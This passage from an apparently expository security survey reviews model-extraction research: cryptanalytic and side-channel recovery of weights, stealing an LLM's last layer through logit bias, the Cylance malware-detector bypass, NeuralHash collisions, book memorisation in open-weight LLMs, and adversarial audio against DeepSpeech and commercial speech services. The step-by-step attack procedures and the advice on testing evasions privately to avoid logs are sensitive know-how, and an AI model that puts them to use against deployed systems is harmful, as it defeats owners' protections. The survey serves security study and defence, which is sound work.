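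*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind to produce a functionally equivalent copy, but the work required grew exponentially. In 2025, Carlini and others introduced a faster method that in theory requires only polynomial work. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this for deep networks, where some neurons are almost always active and so rarely cause a bend. The experiments by Carlini and others also relied on inside access to the model for some steps and skipped sorting the boundary points by neuron, which would have taken weeks.

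Two groups removed much of this difficulty in 2026. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found a quicker way to sort the points, which cut the time for 2,000 points from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute in a test. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, classic image recogniser, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so the attacker can combine evidence from all positions.

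*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. The attack recovers the signs from boundary points the attacker has already collected, so this step usually needs no new queries. The copies gave the same label as the original on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise test inputs, but the figure may differ for real images.

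The table compares the main results.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons | 3 million queries, under an hour | All parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw scores | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons | About 930 million queries, 20 hours | Copy complete on 73% of the input space |
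| Shen and colleagues | Raw scores, without knowing the architecture | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 8 million queries, 44 minutes | Architecture and all parameters |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | 4 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Almost 5 billion queries for the third layer alone | Two layers and 26 neurons of the third, without signs |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 400,000 boundary points for six layers | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |

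An attacker who sees only a model's labels can't learn how confident the model is. For example, a voice detector with weights 4 and −6 and a bias of 1 gives the same labels as one with weights 8 and −12 and a bias of 2, because doubling a score doesn't change whether it is above zero. The difference in scale hardly matters for adversarial examples, since the gradients (4, −6) and (8, −12) point in the same direction.

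### Networks without kinks

Many networks use smooth curves instead of ReLU, for example in the LSTM layers of Google's offline speech recogniser and the feed-forward blocks of many language models. A smooth curve has no kinks, but how it bends also depends on the weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measured this curvature in small image models with 8,193 queries. The weight directions they recovered for a block's first layer had an average cosine similarity above 0.91 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

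However, they queried the block directly and received its raw output. A customer of an ordinary service sends text or a picture to the whole model and can't choose the numbers that reach a block in the middle. Access to a single block may be possible if a company splits a model between machines, but this is unusual.

Theorists have also begun to study attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries can recover the weights of a simple attention model, though it describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the theory to one-layer models with several attention units working in parallel.

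### The last layer of a language model

The best-known extraction from commercial models starts from the model's output. A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token is a word or part of a word. The vocabulary is much larger than h. LLaMA's largest version, for instance, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

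A model with a width of 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens might have the column (2, −1, 3) as its last layer. If the hidden number is 4, the scores are (8, −4, 12), and if it is −1, they are (−2, 1, −3). The scores are a multiple of the same column for every prompt. An outsider who notices this can work out that the width is 1 and recover the column up to a scaling factor. The factor remains unknown because the column (4, −2, 6) with half the hidden number would give the same scores.

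In a model of width h, each list of scores is a linear combination of the h columns of W. The attacker sends more than h different prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are linearly independent. This count stops growing at h. The same lists reveal W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, which replaces the scaling factor.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested the method on six models with public weights. They recovered the width almost exactly for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the official 768, because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

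Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers use a setting called logit bias to add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker could give four tokens a bonus large enough to put them in the top five along with the token that was already most likely, then subtract the bonus to get their scores relative to that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25,000 queries would reveal every score for one prompt.

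OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed the widths afterwards.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

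The estimates are for models whose last layer the researchers chose not to extract, for security reasons. They deleted the data they had collected, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two newer models. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even if a service hides the log-probabilities, an attacker who can still set the logit bias can find the scores by trial and error, though this takes about 3.7 queries per score instead of one query for every four scores.

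The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA, it has 8,192 × 32,000 ≈ 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the total. The width gives competitors a clue to the model's size, but the attacker still can't run the model or compute how its output changes with the input. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to recover the layer before it.

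### Power and electromagnetic signals

Side-channel attacks on weights work because a chip's power use depends slightly on how many of the bits it handles are ones, or on how many change from one step to the next. The attacker records the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation while the model processes known inputs, then tests guesses for a weight against the recordings.

Suppose a weight is either 5 or 6, and the chip multiplies it by an input of 3 and then by one of 5. If the weight is 5, the products are 15 and 25, or 1111 and 11001 in binary, which have four ones and three ones. If it is 6, the products are 18 and 30, or 10010 and 11110, which have two ones and four ones. A signal that weakens from the first input to the second therefore suggests that the weight is 5. Real signals are very noisy, so the attacker repeats this over many recordings, called traces, and picks the guess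 whose predictions correlate best with them.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) applied this to the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for running models inside devices such as robots and cameras. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attackers had physical access to the device, knew the architecture and chose the inputs. They used a probe near the graphics processor to record about 15 million traces over ten days, then recovered weights and biases of convolutional layers from the traces.

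In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) have gone furthest since then. They attacked the newer Jetson Orin Nano and read weights from its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that most large models now run on. These circuits do many calculations at once, which hides the signal of any single one, so the researchers predicted the combined signal of 32 parallel threads. They also used the fact that a network applies each weight to many parts of the input. Both steps made the attack more efficient. The target was still a small network, with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each.

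They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card while it ran a language model. They detected a signal from 100 centimetres away, through glass, and it varied with things like the number of tokens the model generated. They call this part exploratory. It shows that some information about the weights reaches that far, but they did not recover a language model this way.

A side-channel attack on a complete, realistic network would be much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, know of no attack that has recovered every layer of one from such a device. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements to see what difficulties would remain. Ten traces were more than enough to find the key of the AES cipher. Making a usable copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 traces, and copying the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000. For ResNet-18,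 which has 21 layers by their count, even 200,000 weren't enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces.

Part of the problem is that when a chip adds a small product to a large running total, it may round away the difference between possible weights, so several of them produce the same result and the same signal. The data also vary less in deeper layers, so the attacker has less to compare. Some current research still targets individual weights. For example, *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a power attack for recovering one 32-bit weight.

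Most of these attacks need a probe within millimetres of the chip, so they mainly threaten models on devices that customers own. A locked-down camera or robot with no readable model file might still leak its parameters this way. Side channels can also reveal the architecture alone, which is usually easier than recovering the parameters.

### Exact copies, equivalent copies and imitations

These methods differ in how closely their copies match the original model. An exact copy has the same parameters, and the simplest way to get one is to steal the file. Attackers can also try to get one through side-channel attacks, because these measure the actual numbers on the chip. Queries alone can't guarantee an exact copy, since networks that differ only in the order of their neurons or the scale of their weights give identical answers.

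With a functionally equivalent copy, the outputs match even if the parameters don't. Carlini and colleagues gave this a precise definition in 2020. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for an input drawn at random from the set,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest error allowed and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. The copy of the digit recogniser had ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0. The eight-layer copy by Liu and colleagues had a relative error of at most 0.04%, but δ was 0.26, so the error could be any size on about a quarter of inputs. Where two models give the same outputs, they also have the same gradient, so an equivalent copy is as useful as an exact one for making adversarial examples.

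An imitation trained on the original model's answers may do the same task just as well but make different mistakes. An attacker can learn little about the original's parameters from the imitation's, because two networks can behave alike and have very different weights, as Hasan and Vassilev note. Adversarial examples made on the imitation often work on the original too, but not always, because the two models' gradients may differ.

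Attackers may not need to recover a model's weights precisely. In noise-free simulations, Qaiss and colleagues needed far fewer traces to build a copy that classified about as accurately as the original than to recover the exact weights. They expect the approximate copy to be useful as a surrogate.

For large language models, an imitation is the only one of the three that outsiders can realistically get without the file. Carlini and colleagues listed the obstacles to a full extraction in 2024. These models take words as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount to look for kinks. They also use smooth functions, attention and other components that the attacks couldn't handle, return scores with limited precision, and are much larger. The work on curvature and attention has since addressed some of these components, but only with direct access to a block or for one-layer models.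 Even at 30 queries per parameter, the rate for a single hidden layer, a model with 70 billion parameters would require about 2 trillion queries.

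## Running a leaked copy to generate predictions

Anyone with a model's parameters and architecture can run it on any input and get the output the owner's model would give. The owner's query limits, charges and logs don't apply, so only computing power limits how many queries they can run. An ordinary laptop can run a small malware or image classifier thousands of times an hour. A language model of miqu's size needs several large graphics processors unless its holder compresses it.

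Running a leaked copy takes less skill than the extraction attacks and requires no gradient calculations. It still helps an attacker a great deal, because they can find out in advance which inputs the model will get wrong.

### What else has to match

A deployed system usually contains more than the model, so someone with a leaked copy can predict the system's behaviour only to the extent that they can reproduce the other parts.

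Preprocessing is anything the owner does to an input before the model receives it, such as resizing a picture or cleaning up a recording. Suppose the voice detector's owner runs a noise filter that halves the hiss. The altered slice from earlier, (0.55, 0.55), fools the bare neuron, which gives it a score of −0.1. In the real service the filter changes the slice to (0.55, 0.275), and the score is

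s = 4·0.55 − 6·0.275 + 1 = 1.55

so the output is still "voice". The attacker has all the right weights and still gets the wrong prediction. Some inputs also come from the owner's records. Anyone with the fraud-screening tree can run it, but the result depends on the age of the account and the number of recent payment attempts, which the attacker has to know or guess.

The text a language model produces depends partly on its decoding settings. The model scores the possible next tokens, and the service converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Before the conversion, the service divides the scores by a setting called temperature. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.5 gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the service draws tokens at random, it may give different answers to the same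 prompt, so even a perfect copy can only give the probability of each answer.

The leaked version can differ from the deployed one too, because owners retrain their models. Mistral's leaked model, for example, was already an old one. The deployed system may also have filters before or after the model, such as a second model that checks the output, and the leaked weights don't include these filters. Generative models have some safeguards in the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can alter those safeguards.

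The holder can check for many of these differences by sending a few ordinary inputs to the real system and comparing its outputs with the copy's. If the scores agree to several digits, the copy's version and preprocessing are probably right. Filters are harder to check this way because ordinary inputs may never trigger them.

### Testing candidates in private

Suppose that one in 200 altered inputs gets past a detector. An attacker without a copy has to send 200 on average, which leaves 199 failed attempts in the owner's log, most of them variations on the same input. An attacker with a copy can run all 200 privately and send only the one that worked, so the log contains a single accepted input.

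An imperfect copy is still useful. If four out of five inputs that succeed on the copy also succeed on the real system, the attacker needs an average of 1.25 attempts on the real system to succeed, instead of 200. Needing fewer attempts matters most when a failure has consequences, for instance if the bank freezes a card after a blocked payment.

### Cylance's malware detector

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber used private testing to get past BlackBerry's antivirus product, CylancePROTECT. The product used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. It ran on customers' computers, so every customer had an encrypted copy of the model.

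Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers reproduced a score from Cylance's antivirus product using their own program. With detailed logging switched on, the product recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. The researchers changed one byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and the product scored the file at −852. They expected to spend days or weeks decrypting and analysing the model, but found that a small program of their own could call the product's scoring function directly. It gave the same file −0.852764. The two scores match apart from their scale, which is good evidence that the researchers' setup had the right version and preprocessing.

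The researchers then followed the calculation step by step. The software measures a program's properties, such as its date stamp and the text it contains, and turns them into 7,000 numbers. Three matrices convert these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to the score. The matrices have about 1.86 million weights in total (7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256). A separate mechanism can override the score if a program closely resembles an entry on a list of exceptions.

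Imitating one of the listed programs looked too hard because thousands of features would have to match. But the list named a popular game, and the researchers guessed that the developers had also retrained the main network to score the game as harmless. They added text from the game to the Mimikatz file, which didn't change what the tool did, and the score rose from −852 to 999. The model's data, which they had already decrypted, included a coded list of the pieces of text that counted toward the score. They compared the game's text with this list and cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes.

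The method worked on all ten programs in a published list of the top malware for May 2019. In a larger test of 384 malicious files, the detector rated 340 (88.54%) as harmless. The researchers did this without using a gradient, and they say they are not AI experts. They also ran some of the altered programs on machines with the product installed, and no other part of the product blocked them.

BlackBerry learned of the problem when Skylight published it on 18 July. Loeb (2019) points out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that researchers who follow responsible disclosure would have told the company first. By 21 July BlackBerry had confirmed a flaw but disputed Skylight's claim that it was a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019) said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company removed the features that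 were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight.

The two sides also disagreed about the success rate. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives it as about 85% in the reported tests and 50% in Cylance's own. Even 50% is high for an attacker who can score files privately, because they can discard the ones that fail. The centre expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for other manipulation, since researchers had deceived similar networks in other fields.

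It isn't clear how complete the repair was. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the company asked an outside testing firm, SE Labs, to check the latest version of CylancePROTECT. On 7 September, Skylight said the bypass still worked on the home edition, a separate product. Skylight had no way to test the enterprise edition.

### Apple's NeuralHash

Skylight could test attacks on nearly the whole product because nearly all of it was on the customer's computer. Apple, by contrast, designed its photo-scanning system to keep some of the checks on its own servers.

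NeuralHash is a neural network for recognising copies of known images. It turns a picture into a hash, a string of 96 bits. The hash should stay the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and should differ for any other picture. In early August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted database of hashes of known material.

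Apple's operating system already contained the network. On 17 or 18 August (news reports differ), a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working reconstruction. The developer had found the code in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Within hours, someone else used the reconstruction to make a collision, a pair of clearly different images with the same hash.

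Attackers often use the gradient to craft pairs of images with the same hash, but people can also use a leaked copy to look for accidental collisions by hashing many ordinary pictures. Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, hashed 1.43 million images from ImageNet, a public collection. Roboflow's *NeuralHash Collisions* (19 August 2021) reports 595 collisions besides exact duplicates. Nearly all were resized, cropped or watermarked versions of the same picture, which NeuralHash is supposed to match. In the only two errors, a nail matched a ski and a hatchet matched a nematode worm.

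The collection contains about 1 trillion pairs of images (Dwyer's figure of 2 trillion counts each pair twice), so errors were rare. Dwyer thought the rate was plausibly similar to that of Apple, which found 3 false matches when it compared 100 million photos with the database.

Photos of faces gave much worse results. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the network from an iPhone and hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities. They used no gradient and didn't need to know the network's design. Hashing the photos through a service at one query per minute would have taken 141 days.

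The researchers found 12 false collisions, the first after about 70,000 photos. If the 96 bits were evenly distributed and independent, the first would be expected after about 2⁴⁸ photos, or 281 trillion. But many bits have the same value in most face photos, and some pairs of bits tend to agree. Heavy blurring raised the number of false collisions to 270. The researchers found none in pictures without people.

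NeuralHash also missed about 65% of the expected matches among at least 4,629 duplicate or very similar face photos. The test counted only identical hashes, but Apple's design also allowed for near matches, which would reduce the misses. Dwyer had already reported two natural collisions with identical hashes in 2021, although the paper describes its own as the first. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions.

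Motherboard reported in *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* that Apple responded to the first collisions in 2021 by saying the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one for iCloud Photos. Apple also said that NeuralHash wasn't meant to be secret. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

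Apple's second point is stronger, because the company had planned for people to inspect the network. Apple (2021) explains in its security review that NeuralHash was part of the operating system so that researchers could verify how it behaved. Apple would be able to decrypt matching photos only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. Its servers would then check low-resolution versions of those photos with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would look at any that still matched.

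Apple kept the second hash private, so someone who wanted to frame another person could test images against NeuralHash but not against the second hash. They would also need to know a hash in the encrypted database. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, anyone who knew of an image in the database could calculate its hash with the leaked copy.

The threshold would have protected less against a deliberate attack than against accidental matches. Apple set it at 30 matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion, even if NeuralHash wrongly matched one photo in a million. That calculation assumes errors are accidental, but someone who can craft one matching image can probably craft 30. The second hash and the reviewers would have had to stop such an attack. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher at Berkeley, told Motherboard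 that the most an attacker could do was annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images until Apple filtered them out.

Apple never launched the system, so nobody could test these protections in use. The company confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a newer version on Macs, apparently in use since early 2024, with a rate of false matches very similar to the earlier version's.

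### Full probabilities and internal values

A copy also reveals numbers that a service normally hides. A customer of the voice detector may see only the word "voice", while someone with a copy sees a score of 0.4 and knows the decision was close. Skylight could inspect all 7,000 features and both sets of 256 intermediate values in Cylance's model. A copy of a language model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, whereas OpenAI's service used to return only the top five.

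These probabilities make it practical to measure how much of its training text a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They took passages of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

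p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product is usually tiny. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. They then moved forward 10 characters and repeated the measurement until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.

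With the weights, the researchers need only one run of the model per passage, because they already have the text and can read off the probabilities for all 50 positions at once. Someone who sees only generated text would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see a continuation with a probability of 0.1%. Testing *The Great Gatsby* that way would take about 27 million attempts.

A passage could have a high probability because it is easy to guess, so the researchers also tested books published after the models were trained. In one novel from 2025, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below 10⁻¹³%, so the 0.1% threshold is very conservative.

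The table shows what share of each of two novels is in passages above a given probability. Meta trained the Llama models, and Pythia is an older, smaller model. All three had both books in their training data.

| Model | Book | Share with p of at least 1% | Share with p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
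| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, so averages can be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The measured share also depends on how much text the model receives first. For Llama 3.1 70B and Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens instead of 50. They picked half of the 200 books by hand, including many popular ones, so the sample probably overstates memorisation in the collection as a whole.

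Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. The text scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. They used a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. A service can refuse customers that much control over decoding and block output that matches a known book, but neither measure affects someone who runs the weights privately.

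The researchers call the Harry Potter result an extreme case. Still, it means leaked weights can contain some of the training data, which would be more serious for a model trained on private documents than for one trained on published novels. The counts stored at the leaves of a leaked decision tree can also reveal something about its training data.

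## A speech recogniser before and after its weights leak

Someone who can only run a copy of a model has to find a working attack by trial and error. If they can also compute the copy's gradient, they can calculate how to change the input. The speech recogniser DeepSpeech is a good case for measuring the difference, because two teams attacked it with different levels of access. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu designed this neural network, and Mozilla released an open version. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used its weights, while *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) treated them as secret.

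Both teams wanted DeepSpeech to output a phrase of their choice. This is much harder than fooling the voice detector, which has only two possible outputs, because a speech recogniser can produce millions of transcripts.

### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 of them per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and turns them into text in three stages:

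- Preprocessing divides the sound into 50 frames per second and describes each frame by the strength of its different frequencies.
- A network with LSTM layers, the same type as in Google's phone recogniser, processes the frames in order. For each frame it gives a probability to each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space and a "blank".
- A decoder turns these probabilities into a transcript.

A five-second recording therefore starts as 80,000 samples, becomes 250 frames and ends as 250 × 28 = 7,000 probabilities.

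There are usually many more frames than letters, because a speaker may hold one vowel for a fifth of a second. The training data also lacks labels matching frames to letters. DeepSpeech handles this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns each frame one symbol, either a character or a blank, then merges adjacent repeats and deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "n n o" and "n – o" both become "no". The blank also keeps double letters apart, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb".

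A sequence with one symbol per frame is an alignment. To find the probability of a phrase, CTC multiplies the probabilities along each alignment that produces the phrase and adds up the results. Suppose a recording has only three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

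Five alignments produce "no":

- n n o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- n o o: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168
- – n o: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063
- n – o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- n o –: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048

The total is 0.531. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.531 ≈ 0.63. The same calculation for "on" gives a probability of 0.028 and a loss of 3.58.

An attacker who wants the recogniser to output "on" adjusts the sound to reduce the loss for "on". Reducing the loss from 3.58 to 0.1 would raise the probability of "on" from 2.8% to about 90%. A real recording has far too many alignments to list, but a standard method that reuses partial sums makes the loss fast to calculate.

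The simplest decoder, called greedy, takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Here that gives "n o o", or "no". DeepSpeech normally uses beam search, which tracks up to 500 candidate alignments and is harder to fool.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

While the weights are secret, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one sample at a time and measuring the effect on the loss:

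gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Here x is the recording, L is the loss for the attacker's phrase, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 at sample i. If raising one sample by 10 lowers the loss for "on" from 3.58 to 3.57, the estimated rate of change for that sample is −0.001, so the attacker raises that sample.

The 16,001 queries that one second of sound requires give only a single gradient, which is out of date as soon as the attacker changes the recording. An attack with 5,000 steps would need

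5,000 × 16,001 = 80,005,000 queries

or about 80 million. At one query per minute, this would take about 152 years. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's speech service. At that rate the attack would cost about $320,000, and a five-second clip would cost five times as much.

Practical methods need far fewer queries because they don't measure every sample at every step. Taori's team took 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech, and chose two common English words at random as the target for each. They began with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It made many altered copies of a clip, kept those with the lowest CTC loss for the target, combined pairs and added random noise to the results. The noise was mostly above 7,000 hertz, where human hearing is less sensitive.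 When progress stalled, the algorithm added noise to more of the samples.

Once the transcript was within two character changes of the target, the program switched to estimating the gradient at 100 randomly chosen audio samples per step. For a five-second clip, this takes about 101 queries per step, instead of the 80,001 needed to estimate it at every sample.

The program ran for at most 3,000 rounds. By the end, 35% of the clips produced the target phrase exactly. Many of the others were close, and the final transcripts differed from their targets by 2.3 characters on average. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of queries at about 300,000 per attack.

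The method used by Taori and colleagues calculates the CTC loss from DeepSpeech's output scores for every symbol in every frame. Commercial services don't normally provide these scores, and Taori and colleagues themselves describe their target as a service that returns only text. Their attack succeeded 35% of the time, but Zheng and colleagues report that a later method with the same access and a similar number of queries succeeded 98% of the time.

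### Attacks on commercial recognisers

Attackers can also succeed using only a recogniser's transcripts. Zheng's team attacked the speech services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek this way, with a method they call Occam.

Suppose the attacker wants a song that the service transcribes as "open the door". Like the Boundary Attack on images, Occam starts from an input that already gives the intended output, here a synthetic voice saying the command, and moves it towards the song in small steps. Starting from the song would not work, because small changes to it usually leave the transcript the same and so don't show which changes help. A recording can have nearly 100,000 samples, so Occam divides them into groups and works on one group at a time.

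The researchers tested ten recordings on each service, with 10,000 queries per recording on Google and 30,000 on the others. All 50 produced the intended command, which is to be expected because the search starts from a working command and keeps only changes that preserve it. Five other transcript-only methods they tried also succeeded every time.

The methods differ in how much of the command remains audible. A common measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares the power of the original recording with that of the perturbation. Occam averaged 14.4 decibels, so the perturbation had about 1/27 of the recording's power. The Boundary Attack averaged 8.5 decibels, or about 1/7. At the price Cheng's team cites, 10,000 queries to Google would cost about $40, which wouldn't deter a serious attacker.

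A service can also return nothing, which leaves a search of this kind without feedback. *PhantomSound* (2023) reports that Google's service did this for one mixed recording.

Cheng and colleagues needed far fewer queries, only 35 per attack on average, which cost about 14 cents at Google's price. Their average success rate on four commercial services was at least 95.8%. Instead of altering a waveform directly, they altered the numbers that a text-to-speech program uses to represent a sentence before turning it into sound. A recogniser's decisions depend on similar features. The resulting audio is a stuttering noise that people can't understand, whereas Occam hides a command inside a recording that still sounds like the original. Their method suits attackers who don't mind people hearing something odd, for example in a video with automatic subtitles, where viewers might blame a bad connection.

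Attacks on a live service can also stop working when the provider updates its model. Retraining moves the boundaries between transcripts, and an adversarial example with a tiny perturbation usually lies close to a boundary. Cheng's team found that their recordings survived updates better than conventional adversarial recordings.

### Using the exact gradient

An attacker who has the weights can replace all 16,001 queries with one forward and one backward pass through the network, which gives the exact gradient.

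The calculation has to reach the waveform itself, because that is what the attacker can change. An earlier team had managed to alter the frequency description of a recording but couldn't carry the gradient back through the preprocessing to the sound. Carlini and Wagner solved this by writing the preprocessing as a series of operations that calculus can handle. They then looked for a perturbation δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

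‖δ‖² + c·L(x + δ, t)

The first term is the total size of the perturbation, t is the target phrase, L is the CTC loss and c sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a successful one. A separate limit, τ, caps the perturbation's loudest sample. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with an unchanged recording and a generous limit τ.
2. Run the recording through the network and calculate the CTC loss for the target phrase.
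3. Work backwards through the network and the preprocessing to get the gradient for every sample.
4. Change every sample slightly in the direction that reduces the sum, and cut back any change that exceeds τ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the transcript matches the target exactly. Then lower τ and continue, until no quieter solution turns up.

The attack repeated its gradient step up to 5,000 times. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, could make the transcript wrong but couldn't produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first but soon levelled off, because the preprocessing and the LSTM layers make DeepSpeech much less linear than an image classifier. An attacker who wants a particular phrase must therefore recompute the gradient thousands of times, which is why exact gradients save so much work.

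Carlini and Wagner tested the method on 100 Common Voice clips with ten different target phrases each, and counted only exact matches as successes. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 decibels, which means the perturbation's loudest sample was about 1/35 as large as the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −15 and −45 decibels. At −15 decibels, the perturbation's peak is 18% of the recording's, which a listener would probably notice.

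One example took about an hour, at about 0.7 seconds per step, on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. Preparing ten examples at once reduced the time to a few minutes each. Current hardware would be much faster.

They then made the perturbations quieter. The CTC loss keeps falling as any letter becomes more certain, even one that is already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the transcript is "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change. A modified loss that ignores letters that are already right reduced the mean distortion to −38 decibels, which puts the perturbation's peak at about 1/79 of the original audio's. These quieter examples are guaranteed to work only on a greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcript was often close to the target but didn't match it.

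The same approach made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as speech, with distortion of −20 decibels. It also fit 50 characters into each second of audio, the most that DeepSpeech can output. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easiest and took distortion of less than −45 decibels.

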